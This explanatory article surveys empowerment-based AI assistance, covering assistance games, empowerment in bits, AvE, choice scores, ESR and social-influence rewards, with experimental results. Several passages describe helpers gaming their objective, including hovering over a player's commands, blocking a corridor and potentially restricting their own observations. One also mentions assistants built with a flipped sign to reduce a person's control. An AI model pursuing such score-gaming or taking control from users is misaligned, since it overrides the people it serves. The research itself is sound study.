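# Is increasing another agent's power a safe default objective for AI helpers?

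## What would it mean for a helper to pursue another agent's power?

In empowerment-based assistance, an AI system helps a person by enabling them to bring about more things for themselves, whatever those things turn out to be. For example, it might clear a blocked hallway without knowing where the person is going. A conventional helper works out what the person wants and tries to bring it about. Empowerment-based assistance is based on a measure of control that three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire published in 2005. Researchers have since tried the approach on simulated robots, video game companions and language models.

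In this work, the *helper* is the AI system, the *user* is the person or simulated agent it serves, and a *bystander* is anyone else who shares their surroundings.

### Acting without knowing the goal

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions. At each step the world is in some *state* (where the user is standing, which doors are locked), the agent takes an *action*, and the world moves to a new state. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. After each step the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total, usually counting later rewards for less. Designers normally tie the reward to a task, for example by giving a point for each block in the right place. The agent computes an *intrinsic reward* from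 its interaction with the world or with other agents, independently of any task, as when a robot earns reward for reaching places it has not visited before.

The obvious reward for a helper to pursue is the user's own, but only the user knows what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this problem as what researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ, that only the human can see. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises those probabilities as it watches the human act. If it learns that someone craves coffee in the morning, it should fetch them coffee rather than start craving coffee itself.

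In one of their examples, the user wants office supplies. The weight on paperclips is θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a batch is worth θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If it knows that θ is 1, it should make 90 paperclips, which are worth 90. If it knows nothing about θ, so that θ averages one half, it should make the mixed batch, which is worth 50, because 90 of one item are worth only 45 in expectation. A robot that is wrongly certain that θ is 1 will make 90 paperclips for a user who wants only staples, and that batch is worth nothing.

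So a helper that plays this game well already hedges. *Goal inference*, estimating a person's goal from behaviour and acting on the estimate, is also more workable than its critics sometimes suggest. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a helper for a Minecraft-based house-building game with more than 10^400 possible target houses. With its help, a simulated builder made 158 block placements and removals instead of 200, and the target house ended up about 80% complete instead of 71%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions.

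To infer a goal from someone's behaviour, the helper must assume something about how goals lead to behaviour. This assumption is the weak point, because people do not always act efficiently or consistently. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reviews earlier negative results. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone does not in general reveal both what a person values and how that person chooses. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the behaviour model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that standard inference also reaches a limit when several actions look like equally good ways of doing the task. To overcome that limit, the robot has to treat the human's choice among those actions as a message.

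Wrong guesses can also be hard to undo. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a helper that moves heavy blocks for a person walking across a grid to a destination the helper doesn't know. Sometimes the helper guessed wrong and put a block on the person's destination. The simulated person then stopped beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no new evidence, so the mistake lasted until the trial ran out of time.

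Present-day agents make plainer versions of the same error. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven frontier agents 130 phone tasks with details left out. The agents could infer some of these details from the user's history, but only the user could supply the others. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven, scored 91.6% on carrying out the required operations but got only 47.7% of the tasks fully right. It asked for about 44% of the details that only the user could supply. Adding a clarification phase increased both the success rate and the number of needless questions.

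In *AM-Bench* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues tested the effects of vague goals and vague limits separately across 48 computer tasks. Vague goals cut task completion by 57.2 percentage points, although some of those runs had stopped to ask a question that nobody answered. When limits were vague or unstated, completion hardly changed (2.1 points), but compliance with the intended limits fell by 73.0 points.

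Some uncertainty about goals will therefore remain even when a helper infers well and asks sensible questions. A *goal-agnostic* helper makes no estimate of the user's goal at all, so it needs some other quantity to maximise.

### Control, measured in bits

The usual candidate for a definition of power comes from *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005). The paper sought a single drive that could stand in for many particular ones in animals and robots, and did not consider assistance. Its slogan was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." It observed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status in a troop does for a chimpanzee and money in the bank does for a person.

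To turn the slogan into a number they borrowed from information theory. Call the agent's action A and the resulting state S. The *entropy* of S, written H(S), is the uncertainty about S in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The *mutual information* between A and S is the amount by which knowing the action reduces that uncertainty:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Written out in probabilities, the same quantity is

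I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]

with the sum running over all actions a and states s. If every action leads to the same result, or if the results have nothing to do with the actions, I(A; S) is zero.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. *Empowerment* removes that dependence by taking the best case:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Information theorists call this maximum a channel capacity. The agent is the sender, the world is a channel that can be more or less noisy, and empowerment is the most information the agent could send through it. A can also be a sequence of n actions and S the state n steps later, so every empowerment value is defined for a particular time horizon.

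Suppose a person is in a room with four doors, each of which reliably leads to a different exit. If the person were equally likely to choose each door, the outcome would carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing which door they chose would remove all of it. No other way of choosing would make this reduction larger, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. A helper who unlocks four more doors to four new exits raises it to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Because the scale is logarithmic, adding one exit for a person who has one increases empowerment by as much as adding four for a person who has four.

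Opening a door increases a person's empowerment only if it lets them reach somewhere new. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors, A to D, and a person who wants to go through C. If the robot tries to infer the person's goal, it wrongly settles on B. If it aims to increase the person's empowerment, it opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which the person cannot fit through, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

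Suppose the eight doors become unreliable, so that each leads to its own exit half of the time and to the next exit the other half (the eighth wraps round to the first). If the person chooses each door with equal probability, all eight exits are still equally likely, so H(S) is 3 bits. But knowing the door now leaves two equally likely exits, so H(S | A) is 1 bit and empowerment falls to 2 bits. This is the same as with four reliable doors, because the person could use only every second door and have four doors whose possible exits never overlap. With the same fault, the original four doors would give 1 bit, and a helper could double that either by repairing them or by unlocking four more faulty ones. If every door led to a random exit, the person would have no empowerment, however many doors there were.

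All these figures measure what the person could do. Empowerment stays the same even if the person leaves by the same door every day, because the maximum is taken over all available choices, including ones the person never makes. *Effective empowerment* omits the maximum and measures how much information the person's actual behaviour carries about future states. If someone always takes the same door, H(S) and effective empowerment are both zero, whether the room has four exits or eight. If someone takes one of four good doors nine days in ten and the other three equally often on the remaining days, effective empowerment is about 0.63 bits.

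*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker. An agent that seeks empowerment climbs to the summit, where every trail is open, and stays there, while one that seeks effective empowerment walks down the trails. People often confuse the two measures, and this matters for a helper. A helper that maximises empowerment has a reason to unlock doors for our creature of habit, even though he may never use them. If it maximises effective empowerment instead, it gains nothing by unlocking them unless the habit changes.

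Even so, much recent work on assistance uses the effective version. One reason is that samples of what the user actually does are easy to collect, whereas estimating the maximum requires knowing what would happen under behaviour nobody has observed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) adds a better reason. The user's actual behaviour already leans towards the states they care about, so the helper's effort goes to those states and not to every reachable state. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the effective version to language models.

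With both measures, the designer has to decide which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues counted only differences that the agent can perceive. For example, turning a page with the left hand counts as different from turning it with the right only if the agent can feel which hand moved. In assistance, the designer has to choose what the user is modeled as perceiving. If the model includes only the user's position, the helper will protect the user's freedom of movement and nothing else.

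### Three objectives that look alike

"Pursuing another agent's power" is easily confused with having influence over that agent or caring about its success. The example of the room with the doors shows how the three differ.

| What the helper maximises | What it has to know | What it does about the doors |
|---|---|---|
| The user's control over the world | The user's possible actions and where they lead | Unlocks or repairs doors to new places |
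| The helper's own effect on the user | How its actions change where the user ends up | Keeps the keys and decides which door opens |
| The user's reward | The exit the user wants, or a good estimate | Opens that exit, or carries the user there |

If the helper locks all four doors and then opens one at random, the user leaves by that door. The helper's action now carries 2 bits of information about where the user ends up, the most that four exits allow. The user has no choice left, so their empowerment is zero. A helper's influence over a person can therefore increase while that person's own control decreases, even though the same formula measures both, using the helper's action for the first and the person's action for the second.

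Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. Their "egoistic" agent picks the action that most raises its own empowerment, while their "altruistic" agent picks the one that most raises a specified other agent's empowerment. They note that the altruistic agent's objective differs from maximising its ability to influence the other agent. They contrast both objectives with the social influence reward, which grows with an agent's causal effect on what other agents do, whether or not anyone benefits.

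In an assistance game, the helper shares the user's reward. This objective often agrees with empowerment, since people with more options usually do better. The two differ once the helper knows the user's goal. Du and colleagues describe a person who has to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. One robot moves the objects aside so the person can walk. Another picks the person up and carries them to the far end. If only arriving counts, the two robots do equally well, and carrying may be quicker. But only the first robot leaves the person able to go somewhere else.

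### A proposed replacement for Asimov's laws

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) was the fullest early attempt to base a helper's conduct on empowerment. The three laws, written by the science fiction author Isaac Asimov, require a robot to avoid harming humans or letting them come to harm, to obey humans, and to protect its own existence, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani agreed with the intentions behind the laws but thought a machine could not use their wording, because even human lawyers cannot agree on what "harm" covers. They proposed three quantities to serve a similar purpose without language.

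The robot's own empowerment serves as a substitute for a self-preservation goal. A broken robot can affect nothing, so its empowerment is zero, and a robot that maintains its empowerment will avoid whatever might break it. It also won't take dangerous actions just to experience them. The option to jump off a cliff can add to its empowerment, but the robot would never jump, because after the fall it would have far fewer options.

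The human's empowerment serves as a proxy for their protection from harm. In one simulation, which has no programmed rules about lasers or personal space, a laser beam blocks a person's way but doesn't affect the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that the person can pass. This effect is pronounced only when the person is close enough to the beam to use the gap. Positions right next to the person score badly because the robot itself is then in the way.

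For obedience, they used human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the most information that the human's actions could carry about what the robot later senses. A robot that keeps this high stays where the human can affect it and responds to the human consistently. That consistency lets people learn which gestures produce which responses and so extend their own reach through the robot.

The three quantities do not always rise together. In another simulation, a safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever it comes within a fixed distance of the person. At that distance, transfer empowerment rises because the person can stop the robot with a single step, and the robot's own empowerment falls for the same reason. Salge and Polani conclude more generally that control over a shared thing is limited, so if one agent has full control, the other has none. They therefore prefer the human-to-robot direction.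 The reverse, the robot's influence on what the human senses, would also keep a robot close to its user, and an earlier game companion had used it for that, but it rewards the robot for taking control away from the human.

A designer can't rank the three strictly, as Asimov did, because some action nearly always offers a tiny gain in human empowerment, so the other two would never affect the choice. The game companion used a weighted sum instead. When enemies threatened both it and the player, it escaped its own death first, let the player take minor damage, and then dealt with the enemies. That breaks Asimov's order, though the player may well have been better off with a live companion. Salge and Polani conjecture that with a long enough horizon, designers wouldn't need to set the weights by hand, since a robot that protects human options far into the future has to stay in working order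 and stay responsive. They ran no experiment on this, and they call the horizon a critical limitation. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead will stop a bullet, but it can't recognize the value of an environmental law that restricts people now to protect their options later.

### What a safe default has to do

A default objective is the one a helper pursues when it has no better guidance. The researchers whose work is closest to this idea have claimed little about its safety. Salge and Polani did not present their three quantities as a complete account of ethical behaviour. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare empowerment with two other measures in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, but they do not claim that any of the three is a safe objective by itself. A safe default objective would have to meet four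 requirements.

A helper that pursues a user's power must be able to help when it doesn't know the user's goals. Across the range of goals users might have, they should do better with this helper than with no helper or with one that guesses their goals. Increasing power as measured in bits does not guarantee this, so Heitzig and Potham's *individual power* instead scores how reliably a person could attain each of many possible goals.

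A default objective must do little harm when the helper is mistaken, because every helper will have a faulty model of its user, its surroundings or the relevant stretch of time. Unlocking a door that nobody uses is an acceptable mistake, but putting a heavy block on the one spot the user wanted to reach is not.

A helper that pursues people's power has to leave them in control. The user should be able to redirect the helper, stop it and do without it, both now and a year later. A user could have a high empowerment score and still depend completely on the helper to keep it high.

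A safe objective must also keep the helper from harming others, and the empowerment formula does not do this. The formula includes only the user's actions and the states that follow, with everyone else as part of the channel between them. For a helper that maximises one user's empowerment, a bystander who behaves unpredictably is therefore noise in that channel.

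## How can a helper learn to widen someone's options without knowing their goal?

A helper can't raise a user's empowerment unless it can estimate it, and the definition makes that estimate hard to compute. It requires finding the best of all the ways the user could act in every situation the helper might create. A computer can do this exactly on a small grid, but not for a moving vehicle or a camera image, at least not fast enough to train a helper while a person plays along. Three papers from 2020 to 2024 replaced this search with a faster calculation. All three tested their helpers in grids and simple games, and only the earliest included real people.

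### Adding the user's empowerment to the reward

Du and colleagues called their method Assistance via Empowerment, or AvE. The helper is an ordinary reinforcement learner with one extra term in its reward:

R = R_original + c_emp × E_user

R_original covers whatever the helper should do regardless of the user's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_user is the helper's estimate of the user's empowerment in the current state. The designer chooses its weight, c_emp, which is zero or larger. The helper needs to know which moves the user can make and needs a simulator to try them in, but it doesn't need a list of goals.

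Their first test was the grid of heavy blocks, where a simulated person heads straight for a hidden destination. To score a position, the program simulated 1,000 runs, counted the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. The rival helper inferred the goal by updating a probability for each candidate destination as the person moved. In some trials every cell was a candidate. Others had only two candidates, and sometimes neither was the true destination. A trial failed if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps.

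| Helper | Person boxed into a corner | Person boxed in at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1 steps) | 100% (1.91 steps) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, one correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
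| Cheaper proxy for empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

The percentages are success rates over 100 trials. The step counts exclude failed trials, which partly explains why goal inference looks quick. Even so, goal inference with a short, correct list of goals beat empowerment, which took almost twice as many steps at the centre. When the list was long or wrong, empowerment was far more reliable. Du and colleagues point out that the two approaches could be combined. If a helper had mistakenly put a block on the destination, switching to empowerment would make it move the block away, because that would give the person waiting next to the block another place to go.

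The test suits empowerment rather well. Someone who is boxed in needs a way out wherever they want to go, so a helper loses little by ignoring their destination.

Du and colleagues used the proxy in the last row because no two simulated runs end at exactly the same point when positions are continuous, so counting end states doesn't work. They ran a few random simulations from each state and took the variance of the end states. For a pendulum, whose true empowerment they knew, the proxy correctly peaked at the upright position.

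But variance measures distance as well as choice. Suppose a wall has two exits, ten metres apart. If the user is equally likely to end up at either, the variance is 25. With eleven exits along the same wall, a metre apart, the variance falls to 10, although the user's empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 3.5. The proxy also doesn't distinguish control from chance, since doors that lead to random exits scatter people as widely as doors that work. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy relies on noise being low and the same everywhere.

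They used the proxy to train a copilot for *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. The copilot received the player's command and overrode it only if it rated that command well below its own best option. It could not see the flags, but it stored the player's last 20 commands.

The copilot's reward, however, depended on landing in the right place, so the user's goal was part of the training signal even though the copilot never observed it. The copilot used for comparison got the same landing reward. The experiment therefore tests whether adding a little empowerment improves a helper that already has a task, not whether a helper can rely on empowerment alone.

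Du and colleagues first tested simulated pilots with various faults. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed 11.6% of its flights alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. A pilot that kept repeating its last action did about equally well with either copilot (38.4% and 37.3%).

Then 20 people played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. The order varied so that practice would not favour either one. People landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale).

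The method is meant to increase the user's control, but the study shows better landings much more clearly than it shows people feeling in control. People rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft but gave them less control over the side thrusters, though most could manage with this.

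Du and colleagues tried weights on the empowerment bonus (c_emp) from 0.00001 to 10 and settled on a small one, 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft that is about to touch down has fewer places to go than one in mid-air, so the bonus works against landing, the player's only goal.

### Counting the places someone can reach

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without AvE's simulator. They started from instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and staying in operation. People usually cite it as a warning about AI. Turner and colleagues had proved in 2019 that, in environments with certain symmetries,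 most reward functions favour actions that lead to more possible futures. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead reasoned that if nearly everyone benefits from having more reachable futures, a helper can provide them without knowing the person's goal. They acknowledge that what holds for most reward functions need not hold for a particular person's.

Three proposed measures of how much choice the user has all assume that the user keeps following its own policy from the current state.

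- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the user has any chance of being in after n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the user's state after n steps.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the user's very next action.

The person with four working doors who uses the same one nine days in ten has a discrete choice of 4 and an entropic choice of 0.63 bits, the same as their effective empowerment. If the doors break and each leads to a random exit, effective empowerment falls to zero, but entropic choice rises to 2 bits because it doesn't subtract the uncertainty that remains once the person's actions are known. This makes no difference in a world without chance, but where chance plays a role, a helper that maximises entropic choice could score higher by breaking the doors.

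Immediate choice covers only the next step and assumes that every action leads to a different state, so it measures only how unpredictable the user's next move is. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the user picks better actions more often, which makes the user unpredictable when several actions look about equally good, but a user who is lost is also unpredictable.

The state of the world includes the helper's own position, so a helper could raise the entropy just by moving. To prevent this, the researchers measured the entropy given the helper's actions, and for the calculation they assumed that the helper would stay where it was for the next n steps. In the grid, the helper built a table of how often each state followed another and used it to project the user's position forward. The resulting score was the helper's reward, with later scores counting for less.

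In one grid, the user could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards, but not when it had a short horizon and discounted later rewards heavily.

In another grid, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. With a short horizon and a high weight on later rewards, it instead blocked the entrance, because the user would have few options inside the corridor. A longer horizon of 12 steps fixed this, since the user could then walk in and out again, and the corridor only added to the places it could reach. A longer horizon would not help a user whose goal lay behind a one-way door, because the user could not get back out.

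Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' AvE code on the same two grids. The helper held the door open only when it looked two to five steps ahead, and it left the corridor clear only when it looked one or two steps ahead, so only a two-step horizon worked for both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the AvE score mixes the helper's own options with the user's.

In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The researchers trained a pair together, then froze one of them as the user and gave it a new partner whose only reward was the user's immediate choice. The new partner helped about as much as one that received the user's own reward, and much more than one that moved at random. Immediate choice was a fair guide to success in this game, averaging 55.3% of its maximum when the user had a cooperative partner and 19.1% when the partner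 acted randomly.

In a game of tag, three helpers tried to protect a user from three chasers. The helpers that maximised the user's immediate choice learned to cut the chasers off, and the user was caught less often than when the helpers shared its reward directly. This was surprising because knowing the goal should not be a handicap. The researchers' explanation is that the shared reward changed little except when a chaser caught the user, whereas the choice score gave the helpers feedback at every step. So the difference in results reflects how easy each reward is to learn from as much as which reward is better.

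Another experiment involved no movement. A helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of which disliked one kind. When the helper chose resources at random, 33.6% of the consumers' attempts to consume something failed. With the various choice scores, the failure rate fell to between 7.1% and 8.2%, similar to the 8.1% for a helper trained on the consumers' actual preferences.

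None of these experiments involved real people. In the foraging and tag games, the researchers directly used the simulated user's own network to compute how much choice the user had, instead of having the helper learn this by watching. They did this to keep estimation errors out of the comparison, but it can't be done with a person. They also warn that the method comes with no strict guarantee of serving anyone's reward.

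### Learning what the user's actions change

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains a helper on effective empowerment instead. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), measures how much the user's current action reveals about a later state. ESR picks that state at random, with nearer states more likely. A discount factor γ controls how far ahead the state tends to be, and at γ = 0.9 it is ten steps ahead on average.

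Computing the probabilities directly would be impractical in a large environment, so ESR trains three neural networks to compare them. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation. The first, φ, takes the current state and both agents' actions. The second, φ′, takes the current state and only the helper's action. The third, ψ, takes a later state.

Training teaches the networks to match a moment in recorded play with a state that came later. The program takes a moment and the state that followed it some steps later, then mixes that state with later states from other moments. It scores each possible match by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training adjusts the networks so that true pairs score highest, a method called *contrastive* learning. A network can only do this well if its list captures which states are likely to follow,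 so the list is called a *successor representation*.

The helper's reward is then the difference between two scores for the state s⁺ that actually came later:

reward = [φ(state, helper's action, user's action) − φ′(state, helper's action)] · ψ(s⁺)

Once the networks have learned their task, this difference is an estimate of

log [ P(s⁺ given both actions) / P(s⁺ given the helper's action alone) ]

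plus a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. In other words, it measures how much better one can predict the future by knowing what the user just did. Suppose the user is equally likely to take any of four working doors and takes door C. Without knowing that, one would give exit C a probability of ¼. Knowing it, the probability is 1, and the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the helper had locked the other three doors, exit C would have been certain either way, and the reward would be log₂ 1 = 0.

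ESR scales better because it doesn't simulate the future. AvE simulates possible futures from each state, and their number grows rapidly as objects are added to the scene. Other methods learn to predict what the world will look like next, which is hard with images. ESR only has to distinguish a real future from an unrelated one. The helper is trained on the total reward over time, so it can take a few moves that help only later. A greedy version, which always took the most empowering action available, did far worse.

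The paper also offers a mathematical reason to expect users to benefit. If γ is close enough to 1, then

√E ≤ (β / e) × J

E is the user's effective empowerment, e is about 2.718, and J is the user's average reward, from 0 to 1, over all the goals they might have. β describes how consistently the user picks the better actions. For example, with β = 10, an empowerment of 1 (in natural-logarithm units) guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27.

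The guarantee assumes that the user chooses actions in the noisy but sensible way that β describes. It also assumes that every state can be reached given enough time, which the proof takes to mean that the distant future doesn't depend on the present, so nothing in such a world is irreversible. Finally, it assumes that the user's possible rewards are spread evenly, with no state more likely to matter than any other. Real goals don't fit this last assumption, because people care whether the soup is ready and not which tile the onion was on. The result is also only a lower bound on an average, so it doesn't imply that more empowerment always means more reward, or that a particular user gains anything.

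In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues proved a related guarantee for an agent's own empowerment and showed where it fails. When some rewards are more likely than others, a highly empowered state may give the agent no advantage in adapting to the reward it turns out to have. With continuous states, empowerment can grow without limit while that advantage stays arbitrarily small.

The first experiments used Du and colleagues' grid. With two blocks, ESR and AvE ended up performing about equally well, but AvE learned faster. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR clearly outperformed AvE, which did worse than a helper that moved at random.

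The harder test was *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The user was a program trained to imitate recorded behaviour, and the helper moved ingredients and dishes. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
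| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best everywhere, but the most useful comparison is with the random helper in the last column. ESR beat it by between 21% and 40%, which is a real improvement, though smaller than the comparison with AvE suggests. Reward inference, which estimates what the user wants, never clearly beat the random helper and did much worse in the Cramped Room. Presumably the simulated cook can get a good deal done alone if nobody is in the way.

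In one episode, the kitchen had one empty pot and one that was nearly full. The ESR helper waited until the user put an onion into the empty pot, then added another to the same pot. Filling the nearly full pot might well have produced a soup sooner, but adding to the user's pot gave the user's action more effect, which is what the objective rewards.

The experiments used only simulated users, and according to the paper, real people may behave differently. The paper also lists other limits. The helper has to see every action the user takes, and it learns by trial and error while the user is present. The method also assumes that the helper and the user observe the world in the same way. If the helper could restrict its own observations, it might raise its score without helping anyone.

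The researchers think the main risk is that the user's goal may itself reduce the user's options. In their example, a family that decides to have a child will have fewer places to go on holiday, but a helper should not stand in the way of that decision. The same problem occurred on a smaller scale with the hovering lander and the blocked corridor.

They also warn that changing the sign of the reward is trivial and produces an "assistant" that minimises a person's control. Someone could use it to handicap political opponents. AvE and the choice scores carry the same risk, because any system that can work out what would give a person more control can also work out what would reduce it. The safety of these methods therefore depends on the intentions of whoever sets the sign and picks the person.

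### What has followed since 2025

The helpers in these earlier experiments were small systems, each trained from scratch for a single game. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* has since applied ESR's objective to language models, shortening the horizon to a single step.

In multi-agent learning, Shah and colleagues found a way to approximate the maximised version of empowerment for several agents moving continuously. For each agent, they treat its own actions as small pushes on a system that would otherwise run by itself, and the other agents' actions as noise. In one simulation, an elastic cord connects the tips of two pendulums, and each pendulum has an agent that can twist its hinge. When one agent tried to raise the other's empowerment, the other could swing upright with less strength than it needed when each agent tried to raise its own.

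They also simulated a flock of 100 in which all the other members served a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader flew against the rest of the flock, whose members lined up with one another and gave up their freedom to choose a direction. The objective did not penalize this loss. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests how far such losses extend to a bystander.

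*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses contrastive learning to estimate the maximum that ESR omits. The system learns a set of distinct skills and scores a state by how easily one can tell, from where the agent ends up, which skill it was using. A second policy then seeks out high-scoring states. In Crafter, a simplified relative of *Minecraft*, the agent learned to build shelters at night when enemies appeared. The agent was increasing its own empowerment, so this isn't evidence about assistance, but one design decision also matters for helpers. The researchers counted only control over the agent's inventory. If they had included health, the agent could have earned reward for a skill that made its own health worse, because that is also a form of control.

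Robotics researchers still use goal inference. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) covers robot arms that help a person with tasks such as opening an oven or pouring coffee. It accepts that the list of possible goals may be endless, which was one of the original reasons for giving up on inferring them. Its method identifies a set of likely goals for the current scene, infers which one the person has, and turns that goal into movements.

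Theoretical work has also returned to using goals. AvE, Franzmeyer and colleagues' choice scores, and ESR all leave goals out of their formulas, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that such measures can reward control over details nobody cares about. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines a measure called individual power that takes possible goals into account. To compute it, the helper needs a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal. Goal inference depends on the same kind of model, and errors in goal inference were a large part of the case for leaving goals out.

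## How does rewarding influence over others differ from giving others influence?

Every helper described so far earns reward when someone else's actions can make more of a difference. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn in the same world, researchers have also tried rewarding an agent when its own actions make more of a difference to the others.

The two rewards can produce the same behaviour. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes a small game in which one agent is shut in a box while another is free to collect apples, which never run out. The free agent can open the box but gains no apples by doing so. An agent rewarded only for apples never opened it, while one also rewarded for changing what the other did opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few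 steps.

A helper that maximised the trapped agent's empowerment would open the box too, because an agent in a box can reach very few places. If the free agent could also close the box, the helper would open it once and leave it open, but an agent rewarded for influence might do better by opening and closing it unpredictably, since the other agent would have to change its plans each time.

### The social influence reward

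Jaques and colleagues measure how much one agent, k, influences another, j, by comparing what j is likely to do with what it would have been likely to do if k had acted differently. Agent j's network takes k's action as an input and gives a probability for each action j might take next. The program records these probabilities for the action k took, then for other actions k could have taken, keeping everything else the same, including what j sees and remembers.

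Averaging over all of k's possible actions, weighted by how likely k was to take each one, gives j's behaviour as it would look to someone who didn't know what k had done. The reward is the distance between this average and j's behaviour given k's real action:

c_k = Σ_j D_KL [ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

Here a_k and a_j are the two agents' actions, s_j is what j observes, and the sum runs over all the other agents. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

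D_KL [ p ‖ q ] = Σ p(a) log₂ [ p(a) / q(a) ]

If j would behave the same way whatever k did, the reward is zero. Suppose instead that j goes left 90% of the time when k moves and right 90% of the time when k stands still. If k moves half the time, someone who can't see k would expect left and right equally often. Either action then earns k

0.9 log₂ (0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

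If k moves on only one step in ten, moving earns it about 1.79 bits, because it shifts j far from its usual behaviour. Standing still earns about 0.04 bits, and the average drops to 0.21 bits per step.

That average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, I(A_k; A_j), and the paper calls the reward a social form of empowerment. Like effective empowerment, it is calculated without taking a maximum, but the outcome it measures is another agent's action rather than a state of the world. Because mutual information is the same in both directions, the researchers reward each action separately, which credits k for its effect on j and lets k learn which of its actions had that effect.

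An agent's total reward is a weighted sum of the influence reward and what it earns in the game. The researchers tried three ways of computing the influence reward.

In the basic version, a central program reads the other agents' networks directly. The influencing agents must act first at each step so that the rest can respond, which means an agent can influence others or be influenced, but not both.

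In another version, each agent has its own model that learns to predict the other agents' next actions from what the agent sees. The agent runs the imagined alternatives through this model, so it no longer needs access to the other agents' networks. Predictions are less reliable for agents out of sight, so an agent is rewarded only for influencing agents it can see.

In the version with messages, each agent also sends a symbol at every step, which the others receive at the next step. The formula is the same, except that k's message replaces its action. The influence reward trains only the part of the network that chooses messages, while the part that chooses movements learns only from the game's reward.

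### More apples for the group

The main experiments used two five-agent games that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues had used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). In both games, an apple is worth one point, and agents can fire a beam at another agent, who loses 50 points while the shooter loses one. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river, and everyone would rather somebody else did it. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and an area that the agents strip bare never recovers.

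The table shows the group's collective reward at the end of training.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
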